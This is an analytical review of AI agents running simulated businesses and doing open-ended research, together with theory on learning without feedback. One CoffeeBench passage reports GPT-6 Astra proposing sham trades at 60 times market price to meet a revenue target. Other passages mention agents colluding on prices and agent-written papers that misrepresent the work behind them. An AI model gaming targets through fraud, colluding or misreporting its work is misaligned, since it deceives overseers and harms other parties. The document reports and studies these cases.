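In *MerchantBench* (Shi, Tao and colleagues, 2026), an agent runs an online shop for 365 simulated days. It starts with RMB 2,000 in cash and a deposit of RMB 1,000, and can list up to 50 products at a time. It chooses them from 98,843 real products on 1688, Alibaba's Chinese wholesale marketplace. The simulator bases demand on a year of those products' actual sales. The shop holds no stock, so when a customer orders something, it buys the product from the supplier immediately and receives the customer's money only after delivery.

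Every 12 simulated hours, the agent can see new sales and check whether a supplier has raised a price, withdrawn a product or slowed its deliveries. Refunds and bad reviews take longer to arrive. A supplier normally takes up to two days to send a product, delivery takes up to three, and the customer may complain up to a week after that. The agent may therefore keep selling a faulty product for about 12 days before the first complaint arrives. By then it has paid for many more orders, and the complaints will lower the rating of the whole shop.

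Shi and colleagues tested eight models in two agent frameworks. One was a simple version of ReAct, and the other was Hermes, which adds tools for planning, memory and writing code. They ran each combination three times. They also did three runs with a simple rule, which dropped products that had stopped selling or had supplier problems and replaced them using keywords from a daily market report. Three people with no experience of running an online shop also played once each.

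| Operator | Final net assets (RMB) | Orders | Profit margin (%) | Actions taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three people | 217,610 | 9,442 | 35.3 | 8,311 |
| Qwen3.7-Max, Hermes | 59,460 | 1,929 | 46.9 | 1,366 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Hermes | 52,930 | 3,251 | 40.2 | 4,831 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ReAct | 40,890 | 996 | 51.3 | 7,257 |
| Simple rule | 24,480 | 1,605 | 40.3 | 3,236 |

The best AI combination averaged 27% of what the people earned, and six of the 16 combinations did worse than the simple rule. The people accepted a lower margin than most of the agents but sold far more. They also adapted better to the seasons. In June, their average product was in greater demand than 56% of the catalogue, and this rose to above 80% in December and January. The agents improved less, or less consistently.

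The software framework around a model made a large difference to the results, so these tests measure the two together. Hermes raised average net assets by 53% over ReAct and almost tripled them for Qwen3.7-Max. In CEO-Bench, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did worse in their developers' own coding tools than in Chen and colleagues' minimal framework.

### A year with a 20-turn memory

*YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an agent can follow a strategy when it can no longer see the events that led to that strategy. The agent runs a start-up with $200,000 for a simulated year, accepting contracts and assigning eight employees to them. It sees only its last 20 turns and a *scratchpad* of notes it can rewrite at any time.

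For about a third of the clients, the simulator at least triples the work after the agent accepts a contract, so the agent almost always misses the deadline and pays a penalty. The simulator never identifies these clients, but the agent can look up how its past contracts with each client turned out.

He and colleagues tested 12 models released by April 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 finished with $1.27 million on average, GLM-5 with $1.21 million and GPT-5.4 with just over $1 million, while seven models lost money. These three models worked out which clients to avoid and wrote down a list. In two-thirds of all runs, the model never recorded such a list.

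He and colleagues call scratchpad use the strongest predictor of success. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote notes almost as often as Claude Opus 4.6 and more often than GLM-5, and finished with an average of only $103,000. On turn 7 of one run, it wrote a correct formula for checking whether it could finish a contract in time and a rule to take one contract at a time. On turn 8, it accepted four contracts without checking any of them.

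Showing the agents more of their history helped only up to a point. In a test of four models, three earned the most when they saw 30 turns and less when they saw 40 or 50, while GPT-5.4 did best with 20.

### The newest models against rival firms

In MerchantBench, no rival responds to the agent's decisions. *CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, 2026) has language models run two farms, two roasters and two retailers in a coffee supply chain. The six firms negotiate and trade for 90 simulated days. The model under test runs one roaster, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 runs the other five.

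This test includes some of the strongest models released since the CEO-Bench experiments. Claude Sonnet 5.5 earned an average of $15,925 and GPT-6 Astra $14,369, while a rule-based roaster earned $3,163. So simple rules no longer beat the best models in every simulated business. This comparison is fairer than the one in CEO-Bench because the rule used only information that the agents could see. But Claude Opus 5.5 earned just $5,577, and three of the eight models earned less than the rule. The rule's results varied so much over three runs that only the top two models clearly beat it.

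Some of the leaders' profit came at other firms' expense. Claude Sonnet 5.5 on average offered farmers 15% less than they asked, and paid about $4 a kilogram for beans that cost other models $5 to $7. Sugiura and colleagues point out that the lower prices mostly moved money from the farms to the roaster. Bargaining well is a strategic skill, but high profits in such a market don't show that an agent can build a more productive company.

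GPT-6 Astra issued more than half of its business commands through a trading program it had written. The program accepted offers above a minimum price, paid bills and listed unsold stock. Writing such a program may be a good remedy for Claude Sonnet 4.6's failure to follow its own rule, since a program applies a rule every time. When Sugiura and colleagues reduced how much the models could reason, the models stopped writing programs, and the profits of the two leading models fell the most.

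The experiment also showed agents exploiting a proxy. In a 30-day version, Sugiura and colleagues told both roasters that they would lose their jobs if they didn't reach $20,000 in revenue. GPT-6 Astra proposed that the two roasters sell each other 30 kilograms of coffee at $1,000 a kilogram, about 60 times the market price. Each would record $30,000 in revenue without having gained anything. Claude Sonnet 5.5 refused, but another copy of GPT-6 Astra agreed to such a trade in all three runs, and so did Kimi K3.1 Pro. Adding one sentence to the instructions, either warning of an audit or forbidding fraud, stopped these trades.

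### Vending machines, simulated and real

Vending-Bench 2 is a simpler test from the company Andon Labs, in which an agent runs a vending machine business for a simulated year and has to deal with dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds. According to Chen and colleagues, Claude Fable 5 turned $500 into about $5,700 on average. Andon Labs calculated, rather than observed from a person playing, that a strong human strategy could earn roughly $63,000, according to the research organisation Epoch AI.

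Newer models have set higher scores, though progress has not been steady. Futurism reports that Claude Opus 4.6 beat GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, in a version with competing machines. That is nearly double Claude Fable 5's result, but competition changes the task too much for a direct comparison. The competing agents could email each other, and GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price but soon sold below it.

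A model's rank also depends heavily on the business it runs. Qwen3.7-Max led MerchantBench but lost most of its starting cash in CEO-Bench. Some of these differences are probably luck, since each model had so few runs, but they are a reason not to treat any one score as a measure of strategic ability.

Only a few results from real shops have been documented. Futurism describes an experiment in a newspaper's offices in which one agent ran a vending kiosk and another acted as chief executive. The kiosk started with $1,000 and ended in financial ruin after the AI ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish. Andon Labs has also tested agents called Luna and Mona by having them manage physical shops. Mona made 44,000 Swedish kronor (roughly $4,000 to $5,000) in sales, according to Distill Intelligence, a news aggregator, but we can't tell whether it made a profit without knowing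 the shop's costs. Mona also lost money on a publicity event, which could have been a mistake or a sensible investment.

### Why the agents fail

Some failures start with a wrong prediction. In one MerchantBench run, Claude Opus 4.8 predicted that removing weak products would send more customers to the remaining ones. In the simulator, each product attracts its own customers, so removing one doesn't bring the others any more. The agent had 47 products on day 54 and three on day 322.

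The agent could have tested this belief by listing some of the products again and comparing total sales a few weeks later. The original error was a bad prediction, but it became expensive because the agent didn't revisit its decision. Other models made the same mistake on a smaller scale. When customers demanded refunds, DeepSeek-V4-Pro kept its listings unchanged, while the people removed the products involved and searched for similar ones to replace them.

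In other cases, the agent made the right prediction but didn't act on it. In YC-Bench, Grok 4.20 noted that it had a month of cash left and named a client to avoid. But with six days of cash left, it accepted a contract from another client whose contracts had never succeeded. Better forecasts would not have helped, because the agent already had the information it needed. This is a problem for the premise that the parts of strategy can be combined without much long-horizon feedback.

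Lost or false memories also cause failures. On day 282 of a MerchantBench run, Qwen3.7-Max misremembered the end date as day 285 and stopped filling empty places in its shop, although 83 days remained. It noticed the error only after day 285 had passed.

The most common visible pattern in MerchantBench is that agents become passive. Shi and colleagues measured how often each operator took at least one action when it had the chance, during the 30-day period when it was least active. The people acted 100% of the time, while the AI combinations ranged from 11% to 99%. In one run, Kimi K2.6 decided on day 104 that its shop couldn't recover, then did nothing at 355 of its remaining 523 opportunities. This habit may be a side effect of training on short tasks, since few tasks in a model's training can last long enough to require daily attention for a year.

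Passivity can't explain the whole gap. GPT-5.6 Sol in ReAct was active 99% of the time even in its quietest month and took almost as many actions as the people did, but it earned less than a fifth as much. It had the highest profit margin in the table and the fewest orders, which suggests that it chose the wrong products or prices.

In most of these cases, the agent could see the refunds, the failed contracts or the date, and still had time to correct its error. The failures are therefore better evidence of how agents use feedback than of how they cope without it.

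### What a simulator can establish

Comparisons with people are still very rough. MerchantBench had only three human players. If their results had a standard deviation of RMB 50,000 (an invented figure), the 95% confidence interval for the human average would run from about RMB 93,000 to 342,000, or about 1.6 to 5.8 times as much as the best AI combination earned. None of the players was an experienced shopkeeper, so an expert might have earned much more.

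Simulators also give agents unusually good feedback. An agent in CEO-Bench can look up its cash, sales and cancellations every week, and even the delayed signals in MerchantBench usually arrive within two weeks. By contrast, a ten-year plan to enter a new market might produce no sales for the first three years. The tests measure how well an agent uses regular sales data to pursue a distant goal, but not how well it would do without it.

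The scoring leaves out what a company is worth when the simulation stops. GPT-5.6 Sol had no customers left by day 420 of its best CEO-Bench run, yet its $11.3 million counted in full. Claude Fable 5 still had customers in the final week and got no credit for them. Running down the business can be the right strategy when the simulation ends on day 500, but a real board would also care what the company could earn afterwards.

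A simulator also offers only the options built into it. CEO-Bench represents the product by its quality, because Chen and colleagues found no reliable way to assess new product ideas. An agent can improve NovaMind's software but can't turn it into something nobody has thought of. If coming up with options is a separate strategic skill, the test hardly measures it.

Poor results are easier to interpret than good ones. An agent that ignores refunds in a simulated shop will probably run a real one badly, but an agent that does well may only have learned how one set of fixed rules works. This limitation will matter more if developers start training agents on business simulators, where they can repeat a year thousands of times. A useful test would be to move a trained agent to a simulator with different rules, such as one in which removing a product sends its customers to the remaining products,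 and measure how long the agent takes to adjust.

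## When no outcome ever checks a step

An agent that picks a bad supplier in a simulated shop can find out within two weeks, when the refunds arrive. But some mistakes in a real strategy never produce such a signal, or produce one only after the plan has failed.

### Two models that fit the same data

Suppose a company makes a profit of £10 million a year and is thinking of adding hidden fees to its prices. In model A, the fees raise profit to £12 million every year. In model B, they also raise it to £12 million, but customers gradually lose trust in the company. In year six they leave, and profit falls to zero for good.

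Over ten years, revenue with the fees is £120 million under model A and £60 million under model B, compared with £100 million without them. The planner should therefore add the fees only if model A is right.

First-year results from 10,000 companies that have just introduced such fees wouldn't change the planner's opinion. Both models assign these results the same probability, so by Bayes' rule the planner has no reason to favor either model more than before. If the planner gives model B a probability of p, the fees are worth an expected 120 − 60p, which is more than 100 only if p is below one-third. A planner who starts at 30% therefore adds the fees, one who starts at 40% doesn't, and no number of first-year results will make them agree. Replanning every year doesn't help either, because the results of the first five checks fit both models and the sixth check comes too late.

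Dense feedback corrects a belief only if the belief affects what the learner should expect to observe, and here nothing the planner observes depends on trust. Fixing this doesn't require longer records, since a one-year record from a company in its sixth year of hidden fees would be enough to distinguish the models. A reliable measurement of trust in year one would also be enough.

The theory of *partial monitoring* makes this precise. It studies a learner that repeatedly chooses an action and gets some feedback, but doesn't see its loss. *Efficient contextual partial monitoring with general function approximation* (2026) states the condition for learning which of two actions a and b is better. There must be a function w such that

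L_ao − L_bo = Σ_c w(c, Φ_co) for every possible outcome o.

L_ao is the loss from action a if the outcome is o, and Φ_co is the feedback that action c would give. In words, the learner must be able to use the feedback from its available actions to calculate the difference in loss.

In the example, o is either model A or model B. Adding the fees changes the ten-year loss by −£20 million under model A and +£40 million under model B. But under either model, first-year profit is £12 million with the fees and £10 million without them, so the sum on the right has the same value in each case and can't equal both −20 and +40.

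*Cleaning up the neighborhood* (2018) classifies such problems by how quickly *regret* grows, meaning the learner's total loss minus that of the best single action. Over n rounds, worst-case regret is zero, grows roughly with √n or n^(2/3), or grows in proportion to n. If it grows with √n, going from 100 rounds to 10,000 cuts the average regret per round to a tenth. If it grows in proportion to n, the average never shrinks, and *On the Minimax Regret in Online Ranking with Top-k Feedback* (2023) calls the problem "hopeless".

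The decision about fees is hopeless in this sense. A planner that advises one company after another and sees only first-year profits can limit its worst-case loss by recommending the fees with probability one third. It still loses an average of £13.3 million per company, whichever model is right, and this average doesn't fall as it advises more companies.

An expensive check can give the planner the information it needs. If a survey can reveal whether trust is falling, w can be −20 or +40 depending on the survey and 0 for all other feedback. The problem is then merely "hard", which means that the information is available but expensive to get. A reader of *9 kinds of hard to verify tasks* draws a similar distinction, and expects AI to take over tasks that are expensive to check much sooner than other hard-to-check tasks.

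### Four reasons a step goes unchecked

Sometimes an outcome occurs but nobody observes it. A customer who resents the fees may never complain but tell friends to shop elsewhere. More sales data of the same kind won't reveal this, and neither will an experiment that adds the fees in half the company's regions but records only profit. The company needs a new measurement, and theory can suggest one, such as the number of new customers who come through recommendations. Any such measurement is a proxy, though, and can mislead as badly as the suppression of irregular heartbeats did.

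Other choices happen only once. A company that merges with its largest rival sees the result, but one result is weak evidence of whether the decision was sound. If sound mergers succeed 60% of the time and unsound ones 40%, a success raises the chance that this merger was sound from 50% to only 60%. Data from other companies' mergers can help, but only if those mergers were similar. A joint venture might serve as a small experiment. Otherwise, the company has to rely on theory and argument about how the two businesses would fit together.

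A company also never sees the results of the alternatives it rejects. If a bank refuses everyone with a credit score below 600, ten more years of repayment records won't show how many of those people would have repaid. The bank could find out with an experiment, by lending to a random one in 50 of the applicants it would normally refuse. But a manufacturer with only one factory can't run a similar experiment on closing it. It can study competitors that kept their factories open, but they probably had reasons that also affected their results. Theory about those reasons can help correct the comparison.

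Finally, an opponent may respond to the strategy. Suppose five years of records show that a rival ignores small price cuts, so a company starts making one every month. The rival then begins to match them. More of the old records would only make the company more confident in a pattern that has ended. An experiment can show how the rival responds now, but it also warns the rival. Game theory can sometimes provide a strategy that works against any response. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who chooses each option at random a third of the time breaks even on average against anyone. Markets rarely offer such guarantees because they have many players who can all gain or lose together.

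Combining several arguments can help in all of these situations, but only if the arguments are independent. If nine analysts are each right 70% of the time and make unrelated mistakes, a majority vote is right about 90% of the time. If they all rely on the same assumption and are right or wrong together, the vote is right only 70% of the time. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, expect this problem to be worse with AI, because copies of a model share their parameters and training data. Nine copies that agree about the hidden fees may be little more reliable than one.

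### Learning about year six from other companies

The reply from prediction is a good answer to much of this. A strategist doesn't have to learn about year six from the company itself. Engineers can open a bridge of a new design without waiting 50 years to see if it stands, because they have tested steel, joints and foundations many times in other structures and can calculate how these will behave together. Christiano's suggestion to Ngo that deduction carries over to new facts relies on the same idea.

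This could work for the fees too. Suppose 20 phone companies, banks and airlines kept similar fees for more than six years, and 14 of them lost most of their customers. A planner that treats the company as another such case would put the probability of model B at about 70%. The fees would then be worth an expected £78 million, so the planner would reject them. A language model may have read about hundreds of cases like these, and their outcomes may provide evidence about a particular step even if no outcome will ever check that step in time.

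The answer works only if the same mechanisms govern the untested case. In 1940, a moderate wind destroyed the Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State four months after it opened. Its unusually light, slender deck twisted in the wind. This mechanism had hardly mattered for heavier bridges, so experience with them gave engineers little warning.

Pearl and Bareinboim (2015), in *External Validity*, worked out when an effect that researchers have measured by experiment in one population can be carried over to another where they can only observe. They start from a diagram of causes and mark every place where the two populations may differ. If the populations differ only in how common some characteristic z is, the effect in the new population is

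P*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) · P*(z).

P stands for probabilities in the tested population and P* for those in the new one. The expression do(x) means someone sets x rather than just observing it.

Suppose an experiment in one market found that hidden fees drive away 40% of customers who have a price-comparison app and 5% of those who don't. Half the customers there have the app, so the company loses 22.5% of all customers in that market. In a new market where 80% have the app, the formula predicts a loss of 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 5% = 33%.

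But suppose more people have the app in the new market only because it comes preinstalled on their phones, and they care no more about prices than people in the first market. The loss should then stay at 22.5%. The 80% figure is the same in both versions of the new market, so the planner has to know why it is higher than in the first market. *The Do-Calculus Revisited* (2012) gives a similar pair of examples, in which two populations differ either in age or only in how some measurement depends on age. With some causal diagrams, according to *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (2013), no calculation can carry the effect over from one population to another.

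A planner can gather evidence that the mechanisms are the same. Model B implies that trust starts to fall in the first year, and falls fastest among customers who pay the most in fees, so a survey can test the model long before year six. Engineers similarly test a new bridge by driving heavy lorries onto it before it opens.

Speeding up the mechanism may also be possible. Engineers can bend a steel part millions of times in a few weeks to imitate decades of traffic. The company could charge six times the fee in one town for a year, but this imitates six years of fees only if trust depends on the total customers have paid.

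A planner can also test how well its general knowledge applies to unfamiliar cases. It could fit its model of trust to 19 industries, predict what happened in the twentieth, and repeat this for each industry in turn. Accurate predictions for industries very unlike the others would suggest that the model generalizes, but they would be weaker evidence about a new kind of market, such as one in which AI agents do all the shopping.

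### Agents on unpublished research questions

Research is a useful test because it mixes steps that get quick feedback, such as making code run, with steps that may never get any, such as deciding to drop an idea.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and asked researchers who wrote those papers to grade the results. One question was about how to describe and control the personas that language models adopt. The other was about how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables is given data unlike its training data. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use and separate computing resources for experiments.

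The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and compiled complete papers. Beforehand, nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about this had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. The authors found the agents' initial hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas, but they rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

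Much of the damage came from the agents dropping ideas too early. They tested their most ambitious hypotheses on small, hand-picked or artificial data sets and gave them up when the results were poor. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent rejected six approaches in its first 14 hours, then wrote a paper claiming that the kind of signal it was looking for didn't exist. It still had about 110 hours left. Both agents finished with more than half their model budget unspent.

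This pattern fits the feedback objection well, since the agents succeeded at the steps that got quick feedback and failed at those that didn't. But a lack of feedback can't explain all the failures, because an AI reviewer rejected the agents' drafts in every round and raised many of the problems that the human experts later found. The agents responded mainly by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. They also exceeded the page limit, which a simple program could have checked.

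Kirgis and colleagues suggest that such reviews could provide a training signal, because the AI reviewer seemed better at judging research than the agents were at producing it. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as good. Giving the same reviewer some strong papers would help show whether it can tell good research from bad.

The sample is very small. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly. A second run on the question about tables, using GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software, failed in much the same way, though it found a more realistic data set. Developers have released stronger models since.

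A simple rejection may also hide progress. *three years of progress in 500 lines of code* describes a test in which 12 models tried to reproduce an AI safety experiment. Almost every attempt before GPT-5 failed, but the number of requirements met, out of 14, had been rising since GPT-3.5. Reproducing a known experiment is much easier to grade than answering an open question, but experts could look for a similar trend in original research by reviewing it repeatedly and giving detailed scores.

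Agents do much better when their research has a score to improve. In *Athanor* (2026), four agents spent 104 hours turning a raw four-billion-parameter language model into a general assistant. The assistant scored 48.2 on tests the agents never saw, compared with 47.9 for the developer's own version. These agents also settled on one approach early and rarely checked whether their training data were correct. Settling early probably did less harm here because the scores showed that the approach was working.

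*AutoResearch at Production Scale* (2026) reports a similar limit over 12 weeks of work on commercial systems. In one system, agents needed more than 150 attempts to establish that two goals conflicted under the existing design. A person then solved the problem by adding a processing step outside the model.

### Judging work without an answer key

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Joe Carlsmith asks how anyone could trust AI to do research that is hard to evaluate. He focuses on alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as intended, but says business strategy poses similar problems.

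Carlsmith distinguishes three kinds of work by how people evaluate it. Some work aims to improve a number, such as a model's prediction loss. In what he calls normal science, people judge experiments and interpretations using new data or mathematical proof. In conceptual research, such as philosophy or thinking about the distant future, they can only think and argue. Work is conceptual in this sense if no test is available when someone has to judge it. Einstein's theory of relativity required great conceptual insight, but it doesn't count because physicists could check its mathematics and predictions. By the same standard, choosing between models A and B is conceptual if nobody can measure trust or find similar companies.

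An evaluator can examine either the work or the process that produced it. Someone who can't follow a textbook on string theory may still trust it because of its authors' record and the reviews it received. For an AI system, examining the process mostly means testing how well its skills carry over from work people can grade to work they can't. Carlsmith suggests training a system on physics problems of difficulty one and testing it on difficulty two, to get evidence about difficulty three, which nobody can grade. The test fails if the system deliberately behaves differently when it knows people can check its answers.

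He is fairly optimistic about automating research that experiments can check, and thinks such research could improve the methods for evaluating research that they can't. For example, non-specialists could use an AI system to try to reproduce recent string theory results that were not in its training data. Specialists already know those results, so they could check whether the method works.

Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute are more pessimistic. They worry about tasks that lack clear criteria and that people systematically misjudge. If people train a system by rewarding work they approve of, the remaining errors will tend to be those that people miss. Science usually corrects such errors eventually, when later experiments fail. But if researchers wrongly conclude that a dangerous AI system is safe, the first clear sign of the error could be a catastrophe. The planner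 in the fee example has a smaller version of this problem.

In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had agents write 117 computer science papers. An AI reviewer that saw only the manuscripts scored the best agent's papers about as high as the average human submission to a major conference. Scores dropped sharply when reviewers could also inspect the underlying code and results. For one agent, 77% of the papers didn't match the work behind them.

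Carlsmith's test with physics problems could mislead people too, because success at one level of difficulty may be weak evidence of success at the next. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2026) ranked the questions in six data sets by difficulty, based on how thousands of language models had answered them. Training on either easy or hard questions didn't reliably improve performance across the whole range.

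### From checkable answers to open-ended ones

Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested how well training on checkable answers carries over to open-ended conversation in *Where and What to Reward?*. They trained copies of a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on 5,000 prompts each. For some copies, a *verifier* rewarded a correct final answer, and for others, a *reward model* trained on human preferences scored the whole response. The last two columns show how often a language-model judge preferred the trained model's answers to those of a comparison model.

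| Training prompts and reward | Mathematics (MATH500, %) | Conversation (AlpacaEval 2, %) | Conversation (Arena-Hard, %) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 71.6 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics, verifier | 79.8 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Conversation, reward model | 79.2 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

Training on mathematics with a verifier greatly improved conversation, so skills carry over from checkable tasks. But training on conversation with a reward model improved it much more. More checkable questions didn't seem to close the gap. Another model, trained with 46 times as many prompts from a wider range of subjects, scored only 30.3% on AlpacaEval 2.

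Being good at conversation is very different from being good at strategy. People can usually tell whether they like an answer, so their preferences are a useful signal even when there is no correct answer to compare it with. Their preferences between two ten-year plans would be much less reliable. The untrained model was also poor at conversation, so some of its gain there after training on mathematics may have come from learning to answer prompts properly.

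For *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) collected 951 critiques of arguments on subjects such as ethics, politics and decision theory, and had experts rate them. Rating critiques is closer to the judgement a strategist needs when no outcome is available. They think people can often agree on whether an objection succeeds even if they can't agree on the conclusion.

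One argument in the collection tries to derive a moral duty from facts alone. Its premises are that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie ought to marry Madeline and that all her beliefs are true, and it concludes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline. A critique wrongly objects that the first premise already contains an "ought", when the premise only reports what she believes. Three experts gave the critique overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05 out of 1, but Claude Opus 4 rated its strength at 0.9.

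More capable models generally agreed better with the experts, which gives some support to the reply from prediction. But letting models reason at length before answering usually didn't help, even though it has greatly improved their results in mathematics and programming. One person provided about two-thirds of the ratings, and the models were from 2025, so the experiments are worth repeating with more raters and the newest models.
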